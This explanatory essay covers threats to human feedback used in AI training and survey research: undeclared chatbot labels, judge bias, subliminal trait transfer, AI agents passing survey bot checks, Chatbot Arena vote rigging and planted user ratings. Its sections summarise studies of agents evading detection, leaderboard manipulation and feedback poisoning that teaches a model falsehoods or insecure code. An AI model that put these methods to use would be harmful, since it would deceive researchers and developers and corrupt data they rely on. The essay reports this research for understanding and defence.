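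Developers can use human labels for some items and AI labels for others, as Miranda, Wang and colleagues showed in *Hybrid Preferences*, presented in 2025. They collected about 10,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels, and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on any given mixture of the two. They used these predictions to decide which items people should label. Reward models trained on the chosen mixture scored 7–13% higher on a standard benchmark than those trained on only one kind of label. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

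Undeclared AI use would undo this, because the developer would be paying extra for human judgement on the items where it expects that judgement to add the most, and getting a chatbot's answers instead.

### Judges that favour their relatives

AI judges also have biases that averaging doesn't remove, including a preference for output from related models. In *Preference Leakage*, from 2025, Li, Sun and colleagues trained smaller "student" models on text written by larger ones, then had the larger models judge the students against each other. Judges tended to favour the students trained on their own text. The effect ranged from almost nothing for one pair of judges to win rates more than 20% above the two judges' average for another. The bias also appeared between models of the same family.

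A judge might prefer its own answers simply because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also from 2025, using mathematics, factual knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were more often correct. When their own answers were wrong, the stronger models still tended to prefer them, although reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

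So self-preference matters least where a developer could have checked the answer anyway, and more for tone, tact and flattery, where there is no correct answer to check against. If all the candidate answers come from ChatGPT, as on Project Lily, a contractor's chatbot can't simply rate its own model's answers above another's, but it may well give the highest rating to the answer closest to what it would have written.

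### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A more surprising risk is that text written by a model can pass on the model's traits even when the text is unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in a 2025 paper of that name. They instructed a model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numerical, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

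Harmful traits could spread in the same way. The team trained a model on insecure computer code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained a copy of the original model only on number sequences from the malicious one, after removing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy still gave malicious answers to roughly 10% of open-ended questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points. The paper explains why with a mathematical argument. If two models start with the same internal settings and the first changes slightly, a small enough training step on any of the first model's output moves the second in the same direction, or at least not away from the first.

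It is uncertain how far this applies to contractors. They sometimes write ideal answers for a model to imitate, and a contractor who used ChatGPT to write them for OpenAI could come close to the experiment's conditions if ChatGPT and the model being trained share a starting point. But the researchers trained their copies entirely on another model's output. A few chatbot-written answers among thousands of human ones would presumably have a much weaker effect.

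Raters only choose between existing texts, but their choices can still pass hidden traits to a model trained on them. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) reports training models on particular comparisons selected from ordinary preference datasets. The models took on tastes, personas or even a habit of answering in another language, none of which was visible in the individual comparisons. The effect also carried over between different kinds of model. The researchers chose the comparisons deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

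### Declared and undeclared AI labels

The best argument against worrying about the contractors is that AI developers openly use AI feedback, with considerable success. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, from 2022, used people's preferences to make a model helpful, but relied on a model's judgements, guided by written principles, to make it harmless. The Allen Institute for AI had GPT-4o rate answers to produce preference data for Tülu 3, whose training it documented publicly in 2024. If the contractors' ratings were bad simply because AI made them, these methods should have failed.

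But a developer that openly uses AI labels knows which model produced them and what instructions it received. The developer can show the model each pair of answers in both orders, avoid having it rate answers from related models, and discard all of its labels if it turns out to be faulty. The developer can't do any of this with undeclared AI labels, because it doesn't know which items are affected.

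Undeclared labels also damage the developer's way of finding out whether AI feedback is any good, which is to compare it with human feedback. Suppose that an AI judge really agrees with people on 70% of items, but 20% of the "human" labels secretly come from the same judge and therefore always match it. The measured agreement is then

$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 1.00 = 0.76$$

The judge looks six points better than it is, so the developer may give it more of the work. The developer could easily correct the figure if it knew the share was 20%, but contractors who risk dismissal for using AI have a strong reason to hide that they use it.

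## Automated survey-takers and the tests meant to catch them

The crowd workers and contractors who pasted chatbot answers still opened the tasks and submitted the results themselves. When a program fills in a whole survey by itself, even the claim that a person was present is false. Such a program is called an *AI agent* when a language model decides what it does on each page. Most of the evidence about agents posing as people comes from survey research, but it matters to AI developers too because, as Sehgal and colleagues note, the platforms that supply survey respondents also supply human input for AI alignment.

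### Passing the checks

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program to test whether a machine could answer surveys well enough to pass researchers' quality checks. The most common of these is the *attention check*, a question that anyone who reads it should get right, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Westwood reports giving the program 20 attention checks 300 times each. It failed ten of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

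The press release's figure of 43,000 tests refers to the whole study, which comprised 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions. The 99.8% applies only to the 6,000 trials, because many of the study's questions, such as how much rent the respondent pays, have no right answer.

Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". The evidence for this is strong, and other researchers have reached the same result with ordinary software. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small, freely available models through a test survey, and all three passed its attention checks every time. CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, reports in *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research* that 91.6% of agents in its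 trial passed all four attention checks, against 88.4% of people. This isn't very surprising, because researchers designed attention checks to catch people who weren't reading, and a language model processes all the text it is given.

A few automated respondents can change a poll's result. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each on average, and calculated that adding between 10 and 52 automated respondents favouring one candidate could have changed who was ahead. The numbers are small because the race was close. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 votes, so 17 extra respondents for the other candidate would overturn it.

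Westwood's program also distorted an experiment without being told to. The experiment tests whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a country that isn't a democracy. The program usually identified this hypothesis, and its answers showed an effect about 22 percentage points larger than the one found among people in the original study. Unlike careless clicking, this kind of error can make a weak effect look strong.

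The study has two important limits. Westwood acknowledges that it had no human comparison group. To save time, Westwood also collected the program's answers directly instead of having it fill in web pages. The 99.8% therefore covers only the program's answers, not its behaviour on a page, which most newer checks examine.

### Possible and common

Westwood does not claim that such programs dominate survey panels, and Rothschild and colleagues argue that the study is narrower than its reception suggests. Westwood tested only whether a program could complete one survey from a link, which is much easier than staying enrolled on a platform that keeps records of each participant's identity, devices and past answers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, CloudResearch's cofounder Leib Litman compares the first task to robbing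 a piggy bank and the second to robbing a bank vault.

The comparison works for an outsider who has to create an account from scratch. It works less well for someone who lets a program use their verified account, since the identity documents and history are genuine.

In April 2026, Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and six co-authors posted *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents that measured how often AI agents take online surveys. Prolific funded the study and supplied the main detection tool, which looks for signs of an automated environment instead of judging the answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study's abstract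 describes these as 13 samples from ten platforms and gives a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

Before the count, Prolific had tested the tool on 125 surveys completed by five agents, including one that Prolific's engineers had designed to avoid detection. The tool flagged all 125 surveys and did not mistake any of 124 people for an agent.

The responses flagged in the main study were mostly poor, with low comprehension and consistency. When the team ran real AI agents through the same survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon infers that the flagged responses came from the crude scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades. That is plausible, but any sophisticated agent the tool missed would be among the good responses and look like an attentive person.

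Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that nobody can verify the claims, because the company hasn't made the tool available to outside researchers. Prolific does have a stake, since two of the authors work for it and a third used to advise it, although the others said the company hadn't paid them. A month later, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, cited the findings in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026). The letter also advertised the tool and promised customers double their money back for any response in which an agent was detected.

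Outsiders can't fully test Westwood's program either, because Westwood published the code for generating and analysing answers but withheld the part that submits them to surveys, to prevent misuse. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invited Westwood to run the program against Prolific's tool, which would be a good way to settle part of the argument. CloudResearch has announced a more open test of its own system, with a $50,000 prize for an agent that gets through. An MIT team is to judge the test and publish CloudResearch's detection and false positive rates.

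### Poor data from real people

Gordon's main reply is that AI agents are the wrong thing to worry about. In the Prolific study, the quality of human answers differed between types of platform, and those differences were several times larger than any effect of agents or chatbot help.

Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. A 2022 paper on data from Mechanical Turk concluded that fewer than 3% of its responses came from humans. In studies between 2018 and 2023, Litman's team investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data and showed their owners pictures of objects whose names differ between American and Indian English. Of these respondents, 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The team then held video interviews with suspected bots, who turned out to be people. Many spoke little English and were taking American surveys for the money.

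Litman's company also sells protection against bad data, so it has a financial interest in the subject. But the interviews are good evidence that a nonsensical answer can come from a person, and Westwood showed that a sensible one can come from a machine.

### What no errors in 124 people allows

A tool that misidentified none of 124 people might still misidentify some of the next thousand. If its true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no errors among 124 people is $(1-f)^{124}$. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

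$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/124} \approx 0.024$$

So at 95% confidence, the false positive rate could be as high as about 2.4%.

The effect of a 2.4% false positive rate depends on how rare agents are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 respondents are automated and the tool catches all 100 of them. It also flags about 240 of the 9,900 people, so roughly seven in ten flagged respondents are human. A flag can have lasting consequences for them, since CloudResearch, for example, permanently bans participants it catches using AI.

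*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports the results of other methods in the same trial. The last two columns below apply those results to the 10,000 respondents.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 32 | 1,386 |
| Paired questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% | 30 | 1,485 |
| Questions few people can answer | 47% | 31% | 47 | 3,069 |
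| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 100 | 2,871 |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 96 | 693 |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 94 | 396 |
| Prolific's tool | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0, or up to about 240 |

Even mouse tracking, which was right 95% of the time, would flag four people for every agent. Prolific's tool looks far better than the rest, and the main study suggests that 2.4% is too high an estimate of its false positive rate. At that rate, the tool should have flagged well over 100 of the 4,800 responses from outside Mechanical Turk, but it flagged fewer than 48. The true rate on those platforms was therefore probably no higher than about 1%, which would mean about 99 false flags alongside the 100 correct ones.

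The same figures are also consistent with there being no agents on those platforms and all of those flags being false alarms. To distinguish the two possibilities, Prolific would need to test many more people. Testing about 3,000 people without wrongly flagging any of them would show that the false-flag rate is below 0.1%, or fewer than about ten false flags in the example. The people tested should also be more typical, since Prolific chose the original group for their very high approval ratings.

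The perfect catch rate needs similar caution. The 125 automated surveys came from only five agents, each run 25 times, so they are weak evidence that the tests would catch other agents.

### A count with a human baseline

In the newest field measurement, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, to be sure they were testing humans. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. The researchers kept the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often did, and counted any online respondent who failed at least one as a possible agent.

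Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed. (This measured rate matches the upper limit for Prolific's tool only by coincidence.) The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

If the tests caught every agent, the formula for correcting a detector's mistakes would put the share of agents at about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Both figures are probably too high, because people at home may fail after pasting text or looking up answers, which people sitting with a research assistant presumably do less. Prolific's failure rate was also statistically indistinguishable from that of the people tested in person. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary in the same journal, treat the results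 as proof of significant bot activity on all the major platforms, a stronger conclusion than the data support.

This difference in what the tests detect may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found so many more suspects than the Prolific study did. Xu and Malkin suspected a lot of chatbot use on Mechanical Turk but found nobody using a browser agent in the summer of 2025, when such agents weren't yet widely available. Present evidence suggests that agents are rare on the better platforms, but nobody knows how much of Mechanical Turk's problem they account for.

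The suspect responses affected the results, whether they came from people or software. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 among Mechanical Turk respondents and 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding the suspect responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance.

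### How long the tests will work

Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could get past the tests. Six worked without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all of their agents. The seventh had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on them, and the tests never caught the resulting agent. But it took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about eight, and each run cost $6.23, while the survey paid $1.

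Westwood had estimated a cost of about five cents for a survey paying $1.50, but that doesn't really conflict with the higher figure, because Westwood's program didn't have to get past these tests. For now, anyone who wants to make money from surveys can choose between a cheap agent that good tests will probably catch and an undetectable one that loses money. Tchernichovski and Jacoby don't find this protection reassuring, because the cost of running AI is falling so fast. The protection is also weaker for AI developers than for pollsters, since a cost of $6.23 still leaves a large profit if a specialist's rating task pays $50.

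Defences that rely on a particular weakness can fail sooner. When Panda and colleagues changed how their survey page was built, their text-only agents' accuracy on questions about images dropped close to chance, but an agent that could see the images regained part of the loss. The researchers expect an arms race and warn survey designers against defences that burden or exclude genuine participants.

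The better tests also reduce participants' privacy. CloudResearch records every session on its survey platform, including how participants move the mouse and type. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect that reliable checks will eventually need video, eye tracking or other biometric data. They point out that the people most likely to refuse such checks include undocumented workers and political minorities, whom online surveys were especially good at reaching.

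Checking identities against an official list can also exclude real people. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center study of 11,114 respondents that compared three ways of removing bogus ones. Matching respondents to a national file of registered voters made the results less accurate because it removed valid cases. Westwood objects that identity checks threaten privacy and don't guarantee that the person who passed the check is the one who completes the survey. Personhood credentials, which some propose as a replacement for behavioural tests, would address the privacy concern better than the concern about who completes the survey.

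## Repeated votes in public chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026. By then Arena was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling analyses drawn from its users to AI developers and other businesses.

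Survey companies usually want one response from each participant, but Arena tells visitors they may vote as often as they like. One enthusiast can therefore legitimately cast hundreds of votes. The danger is that someone casts thousands under many names to change a particular model's ranking.

### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt and gets answers from two models that the site picks. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can choose either answer, call it a tie or reject both, and sees the models' names only after voting. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind reward models, to all the votes at once. It puts the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a model 400 points ahead should win ten matches for every one it loses.

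Because Arena calculates all the scores together, a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. If model A earned much of its score by beating model B, and B then starts losing to every other model, A's wins over B count for less.

The gaps at the top are tiny. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on the rankings, lists the leading model at 1,507 points (margin of error ±5) and the runner-up at 1,505 (±4) in the week to 6 September 2026. A two-point lead means visitors should prefer the leader 50.3% of the time. The runner-up had about 72,000 votes. If it won half of them, roughly 415 extra wins would close the gap. First place has promotional value even though a careful reader would call the two models tied.

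Arena's votes also have the same form as the preference data that developers buy from contractors. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, says that when Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares conversation data with the developer to help improve the model. Arena also publishes some of its data, which researchers have used to train reward models. False votes can therefore distort models trained on the data as well as the rankings. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar site that the French government runs specifically to collect French-language prompts and preferences.

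### Douceur's argument

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why a large system can't in practice prevent Sybil attacks without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. The paper is about computers in a network, but its argument applies equally to voters on a website.

It assumes that the system has only participants' messages to identify them by, and that no central authority verifies who they are. Cryptography doesn't solve the problem, because a key can show that the same party has come back, but anyone can make a second key.

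The only direct way to show that two accounts belong to different parties is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone. Suppose a site asks each new voter to solve a puzzle that takes a cheap phone one minute. Someone with a server 1,000 times as fast as the phone can pass as 1,000 voters in that minute. And unless all voters solve their puzzles at the same time, even the phone's owner can register as a new voter every minute.

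Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, ten colluding accounts can admit any number of fake ones. Even if all 1,000 members are honest, a cheat can appear under a different name to each group of ten and get 100 accounts, unless the members coordinate when they run their resource tests. Douceur concludes that these tests would work only if participants had nearly equal resources and the whole system tested everyone at the same time, which is unrealistic at scale.

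Common account checks change these assumptions to different degrees:

- A password login changes none of them, since it recognises a returning account. Logging in through an email or phone company does bring in an outside authority, but that company may happily give one person several accounts.
- A payment is a resource test that uses money. It improves on the puzzle because a fee is gone once someone has paid it, whereas a phone is free again after a minute. But resources are still unequal, and a party with 1,000 times the budget can buy 1,000 accounts.
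- A biometric check can give the system direct physical knowledge of a participant. This requires a trusted person or device to take the measurement, and somebody to compare it with those of everyone already enrolled. A face scan from an untrusted device is just another message.

An authority also needs a reliable way to issue only one identity to each participant, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for doing this. In practice, somebody has to check manually or in person, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

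### How many votes it takes

Two papers estimated how easily one party could manipulate Arena's ranking: *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025). Each rebuilt the ranking offline from about 1.7 million real votes, added manipulated votes and recalculated the scores. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) did the same with about 100,000 votes on 55 models.

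Huang and colleagues could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy without being told which model wrote them. Hiding the models' names from voters therefore protects against manipulation less than expected.

| Study | Manipulation added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 696 votes, from 45,000 conversations | Second place to first |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,127 votes, from 206,000 conversations | Fifth place to first |
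| Huang and colleagues | 381 votes, from 24,000 conversations | 129th place to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 conversations | Up about ten places, on average, for six small models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 votes | Up by as many as 20 places |

The number of conversations is a better guide to a manipulator's effort than the number of votes. Arena picks the models, so a manipulator who votes only when a particular model appears has to go through many matches without it. Min and colleagues found that manipulating only the target model's matches raised it four places, while manipulating the other matches as well raised it about ten.

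The attacks look less alarming when measured as a share of all votes rather than as "a few hundred votes". Moving a model from second to first took conversations equal to 2.6% of all the votes in the data. Fleisig and colleagues report that a rise of two or three places took under 2%, and that the number of votes needed grows roughly in line with the total. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so the same rise there could take up to 100,000 manipulated votes.

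All of these are simulations. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) came closest to a live test in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They ran 100 automated queries on the real site in October 2024 and got past its bot detection. They voted only for ties, to avoid affecting the scores.

### Careless voters

Voters can also distort a ranking unintentionally. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 real votes, replaced 10% of them with random ones and recalculated the ranking. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. Random votes favour no model, but many models' scores are so close that chance can swap their places.

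Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that reversing three carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 put a different model first, while changing 30 random ones barely affected the order. Voters can't reverse other people's votes, so this is mainly evidence of how narrow the lead was. Across the paper's datasets, swapping two models by more than the margins of error took about 13 times as many changes as just swapping them.

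Careless voters are hard to filter out because careful ones disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, and the students' agreement was very low. Comparing a user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's might work better, but it requires many votes from the same account, so a site that allowed one vote per person couldn't do it.

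### Arena's defences and rules

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting rates and a check for unusual voters, and it was adding reCAPTCHA and logins. It said then that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, though it would be least likely to notice the successful ones.

The defences that researchers measured helped, but none was sufficient. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, a statistical test of each user's votes caught clumsy manipulators but missed those who otherwise voted like everybody else. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores exposed some of these, but made the public ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues found that suspending users who kept repeating the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple kind of manipulation.

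They also tried discarding votes for a model when its opponent was strongly expected to win. The strictest version cut the rise from about ten places to six or seven, but it would also discard many honest votes. If one model really wins 75% of its matches against another, the filter removes the 25% it loses, so it appears to win every match.

Arena's April 2026 policy requires a model to receive at least 1,000 votes before being listed, but doesn't mention vote manipulation. Its rules mostly concern developers, partly because of a 2025 incident described in Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to appeal to voters. That version came second, and users then found that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. A developer that wants a public score for a model before its release must now confirm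 in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release.

Developers may still test several variants privately, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised. If ten equally good variants each have a margin of error of five points, the highest score will be about four points too high by chance, twice the September gap between first and second place. Arena now marks such scores as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after the release, which should remove most of this advantage.

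### Planted feedback from ordinary users

Developers also train models on chatbot users' positive and negative ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could teach a model falsehoods this way. Their simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the model's own answers.

They trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them planted. Before this training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of two-choice questions. Afterwards it chose the claim in 51% or 65%, depending on the form of the attack. Its general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

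Honest ratings did surprisingly little to offset the planted ones. With 100 planted ratings about false financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false story 73% of the time, up from 34% with no planted ratings. Honest raters can outvote a saboteur when they all judge the same two answers, but here the honest ratings were about other subjects, so none contradicted the planted ones.

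The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, it produced the planted falsehood in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after just 200 planted ratings. Hillel and colleagues also tried another common training method and called its effects comparable, but they report a figure of only 11% for two-choice questions. Commercial developers may filter feedback in ways the experiment didn't include.

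### What one account per person would change

Huang and colleagues express the cost of manipulating a ranking as

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

$N$ is the number of conversations needed, $m$ is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The three prices are for an account, a conversation, and learning to recognise the model. They estimate the last at $440.

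Suppose the site allows 100 conversations per account, accounts cost $1 each and conversations are free (the prices and the limit are made up). The 45,000 conversations that moved a model from second to first would require 450 accounts and cost $890 in total. If each account had to belong to a different person, and each person wanted $50, the total would be $22,940.

Limiting each person to one account therefore helps only if the site also limits what each account can do. Without the second limit, a manipulator can cast all the votes from one genuine account. The same is true of planted feedback. One verified user could submit all 100 false ratings, but a limit of five per person on any subject would force an attacker to find 20 people.

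A company that badly wanted first place could probably afford $22,940. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a rich enough attacker could avoid detection by hiring many real users. A careless voter would also pass a uniqueness check, although limiting each person to one lasting account would make repeated carelessness easier to spot.

Checking that each voter is a unique person does even less to stop people who vote sincerely but choose questions that suit a favourite model. When Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 copies of existing Hungarian-language matches to their data, without changing any votes, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th. The real effect may be smaller, because some languages had as few as 20 matches and the copying multiplied any lucky results. The largest effect they found, a rise of 45 places, came from combining this kind of selection with extra copies of other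 models, and it required no dishonest votes.

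## Personhood credentials and the experience of the Idena network

Limiting each person to one account usually requires someone to collect identity documents, which can leak. In August 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials* to enforce the limit without revealing anyone's identity to websites. Their paper has 32 authors, from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT, the University of Oxford and elsewhere.

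Personhood credentials were mainly meant to counter online deception, not to verify training data. AI-run accounts were becoming harder to tell from people's accounts and cheaper to run in bulk, so one person could pose as many people or come back under a new name after every ban. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break strong cryptography, as was the case in 2024. An issuer checks each applicant in the physical world, such as by examining a passport, and cryptography then lets the applicant use the result online.

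### One credential from each issuer

In a personhood credential system, the issuer must give each person at most one credential, and must either recheck holders or let credentials expire so that a stolen one doesn't work forever. The system must also prevent anyone from tracing how a person uses the credential or connecting its use on different services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

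A single worldwide issuer would best enforce a limit of one credential per person, but people who distrusted it would have no alternative. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. Someone who qualifies for three credentials could then open three accounts on a service that accepts all of them. They consider this acceptable because a person can do far less damage with three accounts than with 100.

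Governments, charities, companies or groups of them could issue personhood credentials. A state might offer one to everyone with a tax number, for example. To check for duplicates, an issuer can use existing identity documents, biometrics such as iris scans, or a *web of trust*, in which people who already hold credentials vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they are enrolling for the first time, because a person with separate circles of friends can get each circle to vouch for them.

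The paper doesn't endorse any particular system. It discloses that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, which led the development of the iris-scanning project World ID. Two of the three lead authors are affiliated with OpenAI.

Porcelli, writing in November 2026, still describes personhood credentials as a concept and a framework that has not been deployed. But Adler and colleagues point to a similar credential that British Columbia already issues, and some researchers count World ID as an example. The formal theory is new. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) set out to give the idea a rigorous cryptographic foundation, and they want the proof to show that a participant is "reputable" as well as real and unique.

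### One rater on two platforms

Suppose a rater wants to work for two labelling platforms, which we can call Amber and Birch. In the design that Adler and colleagues sketch, she would go through four steps:

1. **Enrolment.** She shows the issuer her passport. The issuer checks that nobody has enrolled with that passport number before and records that somebody now has.
2. **A secret.** Her phone generates a private key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones but never sees the private key.
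3. **A proof.** When she signs up with Amber, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. If the list has a million entries, Amber learns only that she is one of a million people.
4. **A pseudonym.** Her phone also calculates a code for her to use on Amber, which cryptographers call a *nullifier*.

A simple way to calculate the code is

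$$n = H(k, \text{name of the service})$$

Here $k$ is her private key and $H$ is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but nobody can feasibly reverse. The proof must also show that she used the same $k$ in both steps; otherwise she could make up a new code whenever she liked.

Say the result is 4821 for Amber and 9067 for Birch (real codes are much longer). If she tries to open a second account on Amber, her phone produces 4821 again and Amber turns her down. If Amber bans her, she can't return under another name. But Amber and Birch can't tell by comparing their lists that 4821 and 9067 belong to the same woman, and the issuer can't help them because it doesn't have $k$.

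Because of this privacy, an AI developer that buys ratings from both platforms counts the same rater's opinion twice. Putting the developer's name into the formula instead of the platform's would reveal the duplicate, but it would also let the developer connect the rater's work on the two platforms.

Expiry causes another problem. If she gets a new private key every time she renews her credential, her codes change too, and Amber doesn't recognize her. With monthly renewal, she could open 12 accounts in a year, unless she keeps the same key or Amber closes accounts whose credentials have lapsed. Adler and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that replacing credentials too readily weakens the limit of one per person.

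### What the credential doesn't prove

Tobin South, a co-author, told MIT News that the credentials "allow you to prove you are human" while everything else about you stays private. Strictly speaking, the proof shows only that whoever is signing up has access to a key that an issuer registered for some person. It doesn't show that this person is honest, qualified or living in a particular country, or that she wrote what she submits.

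Adler and colleagues concede that a credential holder can pass on AI output, and in one respect their proposal encourages it. One of the three main benefits they list is that an AI assistant could use its owner's credential to show that it acts for a real person. If a rater let an AI agent judge answers for her, the agent would be using her credential much as Adler and colleagues intended, even if Amber's rules forbade it.

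They suggest that services wanting to ban such delegation look for signs of it, such as an account that is active at all hours. The platform is then back to guessing from behaviour, which the credential was partly supposed to replace.

### Objections and replies

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to World Bank figures that Adler and colleagues cite, so credentials that depend on government documents would exclude them. Biometrics exclude people too. In a user study also called *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed a man whose father's fingerprints had become hard to read after years of construction work. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), which draws on Reddit discussions and 13 interviews, examines the barriers that blind and low-vision people face in government identity checks.

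Adler and colleagues reply that services could require credentials only for extra features, and that having several issuers would give people more ways to qualify. They also say a credential might be easier to get than the digital identities that 3.3 billion people now lack. But optional systems can become necessary in practice. Larkin and DiResta (2026), who had earlier surveyed seven national digital identity systems, including those of India and Estonia, report in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* that people often adopted them out of necessity. DiResta also co-authored the 2024 proposal. If a labelling platform pays only verified workers, its workers have little choice about getting a credential.

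Issuers would also have considerable power, since they could refuse credentials to dissidents or secretly create false ones for their own use. Adler and colleagues suggest audits, open-source software and competition between issuers. Competition would help someone whom one issuer has turned away, but it wouldn't prevent false credentials. A single dishonest issuer could still invent as many fictitious people as it liked, and a platform couldn't tell them from real ones by examining their proofs.

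New Design Congress' *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* argues more broadly, from more than four years of research and eight case studies, that digital identity creates brittle systems that enable exploitation and exclusion. New Design Congress also describes digital identity as central to the current US programme of mass detention and deportation. These criticisms mostly apply to systems that name people, and personhood credentials are meant to avoid naming them. They still apply to enrolment, because an issuer that checks passports has a record of who applied, and a government could demand that record.

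Theft and coercion are harder to deal with, since anyone who has a person's key can produce valid proofs. The issuer could cancel the credential and issue another, but if it has deliberately kept no link between people and credentials, it doesn't know which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, security questions or short expiry periods, so that a victim doesn't wait long for a replacement. These measures seem adequate against a pickpocket, but they are much less useful against an abusive relative or employer, who can demand the backup codes as well.

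Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, thinks such flaws may be insurmountable for digital identity and explores ways to give people rights online without it. One option is the *pseudonym party*, a gathering where everyone who attends in person gets one anonymous token.

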